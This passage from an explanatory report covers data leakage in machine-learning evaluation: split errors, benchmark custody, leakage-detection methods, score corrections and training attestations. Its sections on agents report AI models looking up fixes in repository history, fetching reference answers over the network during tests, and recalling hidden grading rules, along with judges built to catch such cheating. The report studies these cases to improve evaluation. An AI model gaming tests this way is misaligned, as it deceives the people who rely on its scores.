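The last row is the most convincing. Random diagnoses have nothing to do with the brain, so the models could only have scored above 90% by recognising people. Yagis and colleagues concede that their models overfitted and that better training might have raised the scores under the split by person. That could narrow the gap in the first row, but it cannot explain the high scores on random diagnoses.

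They also list nine published studies that clearly split their data by slice. One reported 96.25% accuracy on Alzheimer's scans. Yagis and colleagues got 66% with the same dataset and a similar model when they split by person. Other kinds of recording have the same problem. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (2024) reached 99.8% accuracy at diagnosing Alzheimer's from brain-wave recordings by cutting them into segments and dividing the segments between training and test sets without regard to whose they were.

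### Leakage across the sciences

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews of such errors from 17 fields, which together identified 294 affected papers. They use "leakage" more broadly than test-set leakage, for any artefact that makes a score misleading, and distinguish eight types:

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
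| Training and test data not cleanly separated | No test set; preprocessing on all the data; choosing measurements on all the data; duplicates |
| Illegitimate inputs | Inputs that give away the answer, such as blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure |
| Test data unlike the cases the claim is about | Test data from before the training period; related records on both sides; a biased sample |

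The count of 294 papers is a minimum, because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. It also can't be used to estimate a rate, because the sample was not representative of research.

Kapoor and Narayanan then examined research on predicting civil war. They found 12 papers that tested predictions on separate data and published all their code and data. Four of these claimed that complex models clearly beat *logistic regression*, a decades-old method that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Only those four had errors. Three filled in missing values incorrectly, and the fourth used inputs that stood in for the outcome.

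With the errors corrected, the advantage essentially disappeared. In the one paper where some of it remained, it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in *AUC*. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All four papers were published in leading political science journals. Nine of the 12 papers also gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. In one of the papers, a reported AUC of 0.85 was calculated from only 11 outbreaks of war, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

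Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about their data and model so that reviewers can challenge specific claims, but nobody can check the answers without the code and data.

### What later work found

By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers. The list may have grown only because more people are looking for leakage.

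Later experiments measured how much each mistake adds. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) made 600 paired comparisons on eight datasets, and *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) used 2,047 datasets. Both studied tabular data with yes-or-no outcomes.

| Mistake | Average change in AUC | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the best of ten random starts | +0.045 | Roth |
| Choosing a model by its test score | +0.040 | Roth |
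| Replacing categories with their average outcome, computed on all the data | +0.024 | Sharma |
| Choosing measurements on all the data | +0.019 | Sharma |
| Copying 20% of test records into training | +0.015 | Sharma |
| Scaling on all the data | About 0 | Both |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | −0.001 | Sharma |

Mistakes that use the test answers or test records cause most of the harm. The third row shows why, since a test record's own answer makes up about half of the average that replaces its category when the category has only two records. Sharma found an inflation of 0.059 in that case and 0.006 with fifty records per category. Dataset size also matters, and in Roth's tests the gain from picking a lucky random start vanished at about 5,000 records.

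The bottom row seems to conflict with the civil-war papers, where filling in missing values created most of the false advantage. But Sharma removed values at random and replaced them with simple medians, which carry almost no information about any one record. More complex methods predict each missing value from the other columns, possibly including the outcome, so these averages don't show that filling in missing values using all the data is safe.

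Leakage can raise a model's score, lower it or barely change it. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted traits from maps of brain connections. When they used all the data, including the test data, to choose which connections the model would use, the correlation between predicted and actual attention problems rose from 0.01 to 0.48, making a useless model look decent. But adjusting for background factors such as age on all the data lowered performance, and having members of the same family in both the training and test data barely changed it.

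Medical studies may be getting better at keeping test data out of training, but the evidence is mixed. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies. Studies that confirmed splitting their data by person reported accuracies of 66–90%, while those at high risk of leakage reported 95–99%. The share at high risk fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, though the earlier period contains only three studies. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026) rated 85 of 91 studies at low risk, but *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (2026) could confirm a split by patient in only 4 of 16 publications on dental X-rays. Such ratings depend on what researchers chose to report.

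### Custody of a benchmark

Carefully splitting training and test data protects a team from its own mistakes, but a benchmark also has to withstand developers who want a high score. Stoltz and colleagues point out that the people who evaluate these models often stand to gain from the result.

The organiser can publish the questions and keep the answers private. This stops crawlers from collecting the answers, but a developer can still pay experts to solve the questions and train on their solutions. Keeping the questions private as well gives better protection.

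If the test files have to be public, the organiser can put the same long random string in each one. Cooperating developers then search their training data for this marker and drop every document that contains it. The marker prevents only accidental inclusion, and it doesn't work if a developer ignores it or if someone copies a question to a web forum without the string.

With a private test, developers submit their entries to a server that returns only a score. The safest method is for developers to upload the model itself, so that the questions never leave the organiser's machines. Developers that keep their weights secret will not agree to this, so the organiser has to send the questions to the developer's own service, which could record them. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions, but the organiser cannot easily check whether the developer has complied.

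Even a score alone can reveal a test's answers. On a test with yes-or-no answers, someone can change one answer, resubmit and see whether the score rises or falls. With 1,000 questions, 1,001 submissions would reveal the whole answer key. A limit of one submission a week would make this take 19 years, and rounding the scores would hide most single changes. Roth describes a more formal defence from 2015, the *reusable holdout*, which uses methods from differential privacy to limit what repeated use of a test can reveal. Roth's own proposal is stricter, allowing only one use per session.

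It is less clear how much damage repeated use has done. Roth cites a rebuilt ImageNet test on which every model scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower, and attributes the drop to years of reuse. But the models kept roughly the same ranking, which would also happen if the new pictures were harder.

Another approach is to write questions after the model's training data was collected. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates this for a benchmark of questions about pictures. Its system finds recent images, writes questions and checks the answers with software tools. It produced 5,900 new questions, and each update takes one to two hours and costs about $30. Models showed weaker signs of having memorised the new questions than the old ones.

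Fresh questions can also contain errors. A manual check found 96% of the answers correct, which implies over 200 wrong ones, and the top two of the six models tested were only 0.06 percentage points apart. The system also accepts some images up to a year old, so a recently trained model may have seen them.

The organiser needs a list of everyone who may see the test, and a log of who did. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that impartial third parties hold a secret test set and run the evaluation, though they warn that a shared leaderboard can make researchers focus too narrowly on a single score. Models can score lower in a blind challenge than published results suggest. In research on diagnosing autism from brain scans, *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* (2026) reports that the best entries in one such challenge reached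 an AUC of about 0.80, and 0.72 on scans from a site added later. Some published studies claim 95–100% accuracy, but they also used questionnaires, so leakage may not explain the whole difference.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard, original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. After OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and could see them and their solutions. Epoch AI was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned questions and answers with other parties.

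Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most believed only Epoch AI would use their work. Epoch AI admitted it should have been more open with them. The promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post criticising the arrangement, urged Epoch AI to get it in writing. A developer could also gain from a test without training on it, for example by using it to choose between versions of a model.

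In its defence, Epoch AI said that a benchmark of this quality needs substantial funding, and that a client normally owns the work it commissions. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide o3's development. Epoch AI later tested OpenAI models on problems whose solutions it had withheld, and published the results in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

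| Model and problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should do better on the problems in the middle column. They did worse on Tier 4. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did ten percentage points better, but a rough 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from −5 to +25 points, so it could be chance or a real advantage. The withheld problems may also be easier or harder than the rest. Rival developers had access to neither group, so testing their models on both would help to settle this.

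These results give no good reason to think that OpenAI cheated. They are weak evidence about o3's original score, however, because OpenAI ran that test itself when no withheld set existed. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests innocent reasons why OpenAI's figures differed from Epoch AI's, such as more computing power or a different selection of problems. A written agreement and a withheld set from the start would have avoided most of the dispute.

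### Secrecy and errors in the test

Keeping test data secret also keeps out people who might find mistakes in it. Our World in Data notes that only 12 FrontierMath problems are public. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a major update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, although expert mathematicians had vetted them. When an answer key is wrong, correct solutions are marked wrong, which can change models' scores and ranking.

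Publishing the problems would have let many more specialists try to solve them, though the errors might still not have surfaced quickly, since a typical problem takes a specialist hours. For most tests, secrecy is probably still worthwhile, because a leak can't be undone, whereas an organiser can correct a wrong answer and grade the models again.

An organiser can get some of the benefit of inspection without publishing the test. Outside experts with no ties to a developer can check the questions under a duty of confidentiality. The organiser can also publish a hash of the test set before anyone takes the test, then release the full set after retiring it. Anyone can then inspect the questions and use the hash to confirm that nobody changed them.

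### Answers within reach during the test

A model that was not trained on the test data can still find the answers during the test. This is a particular risk with agents, which can open files and run commands.

In May 2026 the AI company Poolside reported such a case in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026). Over a weekend, a version of its Laguna M.1 model jumped 20% on SWE-Bench Pro, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. SWE-Bench Pro gives a model a copy of a public software project from before programmers fixed a real fault, and the model has to write its own fix.

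The team became suspicious because the scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. The copies still contained each project's later history, including the programmers' fix, which the model had looked up. Someone had reported this weakness the year before, and Poolside found it in some form in three related benchmarks. The team removed the later history and sent corrections to the benchmark's maintainers.

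That did not end the problem. In 2026, models from more than one developer reached outside networks during tests and fetched reference answers. Cutting off network access is only a partial remedy, because many tasks need it for legitimate downloads. Looking up how others solved a similar problem is also a normal part of programming, so it can be hard to tell research from copying.

Adams and colleagues therefore added an instruction defining cheating. In early tests, this reduced the copying but did not stop it. They are also building automated judges that check a record of everything the model did. The judges work well on known kinds of cheating but miss new ones, so people still have to read samples of the records, including the model's network requests.

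The hospital could make the same mistake with its discharge summaries. If it tests the model on old patient records, each record may already contain a doctor's summary. The hospital has to restore every test record to its state before the doctor wrote the summary, and check that the model cannot open the current version.

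## Measuring test-set leakage and correcting the score

Someone who did not observe a supplier's tests of its model can still look for signs of leakage. If they have the training corpus, they can search it for the test questions. Otherwise, they have to infer leakage from the probabilities the model assigns to text, or from its answers alone. Every method raises some false alarms and misses some leaks, and confirming a leak does not show how much it raised the score.

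### Searching the training corpus

Copies of a test question often differ in spacing or punctuation, so testers usually search for a run of words from the question instead of the whole question. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, took 15 words from the middle of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and searched for them in the training corpus of OLMo 2, an open language model. Of the 346 problems long enough to try, 183 (53%) had a match. With 25 words, 77 of the 219 problems that were long enough (35%) had a match.

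Matching on short runs of text causes false alarms because tests share stock phrases with ordinary text. The instruction "Express your answer as a common fraction" occurs 6,519 times in that corpus. Some tests also quote public sources. SQuAD, a reading test, uses Wikipedia passages, so it matches any corpus that includes Wikipedia, even if the corpus lacks SQuAD's questions and answers.

Requiring longer runs of matching words reduces these false alarms but misses copies with a few changed words. No search for matching words finds a thorough rewording or, according to *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026), a translated copy. Most suppliers also keep their corpus secret, which is the larger obstacle for a buyer.

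### Unusually high likelihood

Testers can apply membership inference to test questions by checking whether the model assigns them unusually high probabilities. A single question is rarely conclusive, since some questions are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them. *Dataset inference* combines the weak signals from a whole test. The tester computes several measures of likelihood for each test question and for similar questions the model cannot have seen, then checks whether the two sets of measurements differ by more than chance would explain.

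*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested this method and two others on 25 models. One was a variant of dataset inference that has another model write the comparison text. The other, CoDeC, puts a second example from the same dataset before each question and checks whether the model becomes less confident. An example usually helps a model that is new to the data, but helps much less if the model has already learned it. Only 201 of the 335 verdicts (60%) were correct, while random guessing would get about half right.

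Dataset inference gave the correct verdict in 28 of 32 trials when the comparison text came from the same source as the suspect text. With comparison text from a different source, it could report leakage when the texts only differed in topic or style. The variant that uses generated text needs much more material than a benchmark contains. CoDeC gave a positive verdict in all 32 of the same trials, though the models had trained on the text in only half of them. Its verdict can suggest that a model is familiar with a certain kind of data, but it cannot show that the model was trained on the test data.

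Later training can also hide a leak. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations that found it hard to tell seen from unseen text in modern models, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes that training on human ratings erases the usual likelihood signals of a leak. Finding no leak in a finished chat model is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

### Comparing the published order with shuffled ones

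*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs only the test itself and the model's probabilities, with no comparison questions. A benchmark is usually a public file with its questions in a fixed order. A model that trained on the file may have learned that order, and would then assign it a higher probability than a shuffled one.

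The method gives a *p-value*, the chance of seeing a result at least this extreme if there was no leak:

1. Shuffle the questions $m$ times. Record the probability the model gives to the whole file in each shuffled order and in the published order.
2. Assume the questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order was equally likely when the authors made the file.
3. If the model never saw the file, the published order is then just one more random order. Its rank among all $m + 1$ orders is equally likely to be any number from 1 to $m + 1$.
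4. Let $k$ be the number of shuffled orders that the model finds more probable than the published one. By step 3, the chance that $k$ comes out this low or lower is

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{m + 1}.$$

If the published order beats all 99 shuffled orders, $p$ is 1/100. With $m$ shuffles, $p$ can't be lower than $1/(m+1)$, so a p-value of one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles, and the model would have to process the whole test set for each one.

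Oren and colleagues therefore also use a faster version. They cut the file into $r$ blocks of neighbouring questions and shuffle only within each block. For block $i$, they compute

$$s_i = \log P(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log P(\text{shuffled orders}).$$

Without a leak, $s_i$ averages zero. If $\bar{s}$ is the mean of the $s_i$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ is their standard deviation, the test statistic is

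$$t = \frac{\bar{s}}{\hat{\sigma}/\sqrt{r}}.$$

With 50 blocks, a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1, $t$ is about 2.8 and the p-value about 0.003.

To check the method, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text plus ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. They could not detect the three test sets that appeared only once in the training data. All seven that appeared ten or more times gave p-values below one in ten billion. In further trials, they could reliably detect a test set once it appeared about four times.

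They then tested five public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of leakage. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. With 38 results, there is about a 4% chance that at least one would be that low by luck, so this is at most a hint of leakage.

False alarms occur when the questions in a file are not in arbitrary order, for example because they are numbered or similar ones are grouped together. Oren and colleagues suspected this in at least 14 of the 57 subject files in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They excluded the files that the method flagged in models that could not have trained on MMLU. Benchmark developers can prevent the problem by shuffling the questions before publication and saying that they did.

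The method misses reworded questions, as well as questions that entered the training data in a different order or one at a time from separate web pages. Its p-value is the best justified of all these methods, but it applies only to exact copies of the file.

### Fresh and altered tests

A tester who can only query the model can write new questions or alter old ones and see whether the score falls. MaxxBench, by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, does this for DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks. It changes details of the requirements or starting code, for example by asking for lowercase file names, and updates the grading to match. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, by Pengfei Liu and other researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR, repeated the comparison on 89 tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%.

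These drops are weak evidence of leakage because the altered tasks may be harder. Testing a model known not to have seen the test set would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty, but the comparison did not include one. Developers can also cause such a drop by *benchmaxxing*, which means training on material that resembles a benchmark without using its questions. This may also make a score misleading, but it is not test-set leakage.

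A model may have already seen questions similar to those in a new test. Model testers use AIME, an American mathematics contest, each year because its problems are new. According to Anand, the testing project MathArena found that similar versions of several 2025 problems were online before the contest. Testing with altered questions can also miss leakage, because a model that has learned the answer to a question may still produce it after the question is reworded.

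### Finishing a question

Testers can also give the model the beginning of a question and check whether it writes the rest, as in the GSM8K example about Jerica and Louis. Anand measured how often this method wrongly indicates leakage by giving seven open models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of the words in 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026 and asking them to complete the rest.

| Share of the problem shown | Exact completions | Close completions |
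|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 13.1% |

Three of the models might have seen the 2025 problems, but all seven predate the 2026 problems, and 6.2% of the completions on those were still exact when the models were given the first 80% of each problem. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to write at that point. Short endings caused false alarms on MATH-500 too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct closely completed 31.5% of the problems with eight or fewer words left, but only 5.5% of those with 25 or more.

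Anand's best remedy was to compare how models from different families, such as Qwen2.5-Instruct and Olmo 3, finish the same question. If models from several families can finish the question, its ending is probably predictable. When only the problems that models from other families mostly failed to finish were counted, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still completed 11.4% of MATH-500, compared with at most 1.6% for models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. This gap points to memorisation rather than predictable endings.

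The method can also miss a leak into an earlier model that the tested model was built from. Earlier researchers found that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was shown 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. DeepSeek fine-tuned that model into R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which completed only 2.6%. The newer model may have lost the wording of the problems but kept some of the benefit of training on them, though nobody has shown this directly.

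### Test questions that were not in the prompt

A model gives much stronger evidence of leakage when it writes out a complete test question that was not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a search for such cases in four *base models*, which have been through pretraining but not the later training for conversation. Testers usually give a base model a few solved examples followed by a question. The researchers did this for 20 benchmarks, but let the models keep writing after they answered. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test.

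The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any answer options or accompanying text, and the benchmark's own answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no rewording. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model had to reproduce both the problem and the reference program, so a different program that worked did not count.

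Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 158 HumanEval problems, or 96.3% of the test set. In one case it answered a problem and then wrote out the next four in order, including the misspelling "examble" from the original. This is hard to explain unless the training data contained the test file or a copy of it.

The researchers then recalculated each model's scores, giving no credit for leaked questions while still counting them in the total. They call the result the "Anti-Hack" score. The last two columns are averages over all 20 benchmarks.

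| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Original average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE dropped from first place to last. The two models that led at the start both finished behind the other two, but the ranking did not fully reverse because Hy3 stayed ahead of DeepSeek.

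Even this strict rule produced false alarms on WinoGrande, a test made of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. A model that sees one sentence can work out the other. The rule flagged between 12.6% and 14.4% of the questions for each of the four models, but the researchers warn against reading this as leakage. They still gave the models no credit for those questions in the adjusted averages. Based on their published scores, WinoGrande accounts for over a third of the small losses of DeepSeek and Hy3. It lowered every model's average by about the same amount, so it did not affect the ranking.

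The strict rule also misses leaks. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough grading, but its reference programs can differ. ERNIE reproduced the text of 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problems, yet the rule counted only 6.1% as leaked because the programs also had to match. A model may have memorized other questions that it does not output, so a count of zero does not show that the training data was clean. The method is also harder to use on chat models, which normally stop after answering.

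### Hidden grading rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Agents can reveal leakage by following rules that nobody gave them. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests agents on computer tasks and grades them with hidden tests. In a report for R40 Research, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from those hidden tests as if they were in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the original rule.

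*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the test with one attempt per task. Another model judged whether each agent had stated a hidden rule.

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 tasks | 1 of 63 |
| When made to list its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks | 6 of 66 |

One task was to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions didn't specify vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. A model might guess these from a music textbook, and some of K3's six cases may be guesses of this kind. Guessing is a weaker explanation for what happened in a task on radioactivity in food. K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction and had a physical reason to make it, but declined because it said the instructions forbade it. The task contained no such instruction, and the hidden test accepted the result.

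Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 more training with rewards, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The difference between the two models therefore suggests that K3.1 Pro learned most of the rules at that stage. Outsiders cannot tell whether it trained on the test files or picked up the rules in some other way. Either way, its 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5, calls for some caution. Recalled rules may not have decided many of those tasks, and neither study measured how much recalling them raised the score.

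### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Problems other than leakage can also make a score misleading. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 repair tasks like those in SWE-Bench Pro, and hidden tests check each repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave two reasons for abandoning the benchmark.

Faulty tests were one reason. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct repair does not need. For example, one test required a function named "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

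The 59.4% applies only to these difficult problems, and amounts to about 82 of the 500. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left room for a legitimate gain of only about 2.7 percentage points.

The other reason was leakage, which OpenAI tested by having GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns to try to make them recall it. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem in some cases. GPT-5 knew the answers and could have given them away, so a separate model checked for this. OpenAI did not publish how many problems each model recalled, so its report doesn't show how common leakage was.

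Tests that reject correct repairs lower the score of a model that hasn't memorized the answers, while leakage raises the score of one that has. The two faults also make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original repair can pass a test that nobody could pass from the problem alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the problem did not, apparently learned from the software's release notes.

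OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder leaks, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some of the benchmark's tests are so weak that incomplete repairs pass, which raises scores without any leakage. Separately, Poolside discovered that agents could look up the repairs in the same benchmark.

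### Correcting a score

Suppose the supplier's model M answers 920 of the 1,000 questions in test set T correctly, and a search shows that 150 of them had leaked. M got all 150 right, so it answered 770 of the other 850 correctly. There are two simple corrections:

$$\text{leave out the leaked questions: } \frac{770}{850} = 90.6\%$$

$$\text{give them no credit: } \frac{770}{1000} = 77\%$$

The buyer would like to know what M would have scored if nothing had leaked. Let $c$ be the number of leaked questions that M would have answered correctly anyway, and let $d$ be the number of correct answers on the other 850 that it owes to the leak. The score without leakage is

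$$\frac{770 - d + c}{1000}.$$

Giving no credit assumes that $c$ and $d$ are both zero, so that M would have failed all 150 leaked questions, which is implausible for a model that answers nine out of ten of the others correctly. Leaving the leaked questions out assumes that M would have done as well on them as on the rest, which makes $c$ about 136. But leaked questions may differ from the others, because famous questions are more likely to have been copied around the web and may be easier or harder than average. If M would have answered only 60% of the leaked questions correctly, $c$ is 90 and the score is 86%.

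Both corrections also assume that $d$ is zero. If training on the leaked questions helped M answer similar ones, the 770 is too high as well. The search may also have missed some leaks. If it had found only 100 of the 150, leaving them out would give 91.1% and denying credit would give 82%.

With 850 questions, the corrected score of 90.6% also has a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points, so it can't be told apart from the original 92%. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

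When almost all of a test set has leaked, neither correction is much use. ERNIE solved every HumanEval problem. Counting the leaked problems as failures gives it a score of 3.7%, and excluding them gives 100%, based on only the six that remain.

The same problem affects ERNIE's fall to last place, because the adjusted average treats every leaked question as one the model would have failed. The published figures also allow the other correction, which leaves out the leaked questions. On the GSM8K questions that were not flagged, ERNIE answered about 86% correctly, compared with about 85% for Hy3, 84% for DeepSeek and 72% for MiMo. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, leaving out the leaked third lowers ERNIE's score from 59% to about 50%, roughly level with the others. Some of the unflagged questions may have leaked too. Still, the adjusted ranking is better evidence that ERNIE's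 lead depended on leaked questions than that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

### Measuring the effect by experiment

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of leakage by causing it. The experiment used 2,048 families of small programming tasks, half in Python and half in SQL. Each task leaves out one value and offers four candidates. For example, a program might have to select all records above some threshold, which could be 3, 5, 7 or 9. Singh made up a private list of the correct values. Nothing in the tasks reveals them, so a model that has not seen the list can only guess and should be right 25% of the time.

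Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model with LoRA. The weights that LoRA adds are called an *adapter*. Adapter A learned the correct values for one half of the families and adapter B for the other half. Every family therefore had one adapter that had seen its answer and one that had not. With $F$ families and $Y_f$ the share of correct answers on family $f$, the effect of leakage is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\left(Y_f^{\text{seen}} - Y_f^{\text{unseen}}\right).$$

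The gain cannot come from leaked questions being easier, because both results come from the same tasks. It also cannot come from fine-tuning in general, because both adapters had the same amount of training.

Singh also tested a reworded version of each family and a version with the same structure but different data field names. The last three columns give the gain in percentage points.

| Model and language | Unseen | Seen | Gain | Reworded | Renamed |
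|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

Rewording removed almost none of the gain, and renaming removed between none and about three fifths of it. A tester who only rewords a leaked benchmark could therefore see a steady score and wrongly conclude that the model had not seen the answers. However, all three forms of the tasks kept an identifying key, which ordinary exam questions don't have, so recognition may have been easier here than usual.

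These gains can't simply be subtracted from any suspect score. For M, a gain of 3.22 to 10.66 points on 150 leaked questions is 5 to 16 correct answers, which would lower its score from 92% to between 91.5% and 90.4%, but there is no reason to think that M's gain falls in that range. Even the adapters that had seen the answers got only 28% to 36% right, while M got all 150. Either M learned the leaked answers far more thoroughly, or it could have answered most of the questions anyway. The first explanation calls for a much larger correction than the second.

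The gains also depend on Singh's choices. Singh set how strongly the adapter influenced the model separately for each row of the table. Each adapter saw every answer 64 times in fine-tuning, which is very different from a test question occurring twice in a pretraining corpus. The models started by purely guessing on these tasks, which left far more room for improvement than a test on which a model already scores 90%. The larger model gained more in SQL but less in Python, so model size does not reliably predict the gain either. Singh trained only one adapter for each half, so the results do not show how much the gain would vary between training runs.

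A supplier that wants the figure for its own model has to run its own experiment, which it can rarely afford if the leak happened in pretraining. If the leak happened in fine-tuning, as it might at the hospital, the team can return to the original model, remove the leaked questions from the training data, fine-tune again and repeat the test. It should fine-tune several times with the leaked questions and several times without them, because scores differ even between runs on identical data.

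## Producing an attestation that ties a model to its data

Outsiders have to guess at leakage partly because they arrive after training is over. A supplier can spare them some of the guessing by collecting evidence while it trains and tests the model, and putting that evidence in an attestation. For the supplier with model M, dataset D and test set T, the claims worth proving include:

- The supplier trained on D and not on some other file.
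- D has a stated property, for example that 52% of the patients in it are women.
- A particular program, with particular settings, turned D into M.
- M scored 92% on T.
- M, and not a cheaper substitute, gave a certain answer to a certain question.

Each claim names its files by their hashes, so a verifier can tell when two claims are about the same model.

Four kinds of evidence can support such claims.

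| Evidence | What the verifier has to trust | Cost | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed document | The supplier's honesty | Almost nothing | Any model |
| Hardware report | The chip makers, and that nobody has broken into the chips | Up to about 13% more time for most work on models | Shown for fine-tuning at 8 billion parameters |
| Replay of training records | That the checks leave no room for forgery | The verifier repeats part of the training and usually sees the data | No fixed limit, but the cost grows with the model |
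| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the proof software | Minutes for each training step | Shown for single fine-tuning steps at 13 billion parameters |

A signed document is enough between parties who trust each other, but a dishonest supplier can sign a false statement. When that trust is missing, hardware attestation reports currently offer the best tradeoff, mainly because they add so little overhead.

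### Remote attestation

A *trusted execution environment* is hardware that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine, including the machine's owner, and can sign a report of what it ran. *Remote attestation* is the procedure by which someone elsewhere checks that report:

1. The verifier sends a challenge, usually a random number.
2. The hardware hashes the software in the isolated area.
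3. It signs the hash and the challenge together, using a private key that no ordinary software on the machine can read.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. It also checks that the report contains the challenge it sent, which rules out an old report.
5. The verifier compares the hash with that of the software it expects.

Basic attestation shows which program is running, but a buyer wants to know what the program did. In *property attestation*, the program also hashes its inputs and outputs and adds the hashes to the signed report. If the verifier knows that the program trains models and reports the correct hashes, a report with the hashes of dataset D and model M shows that the program trained M on D.

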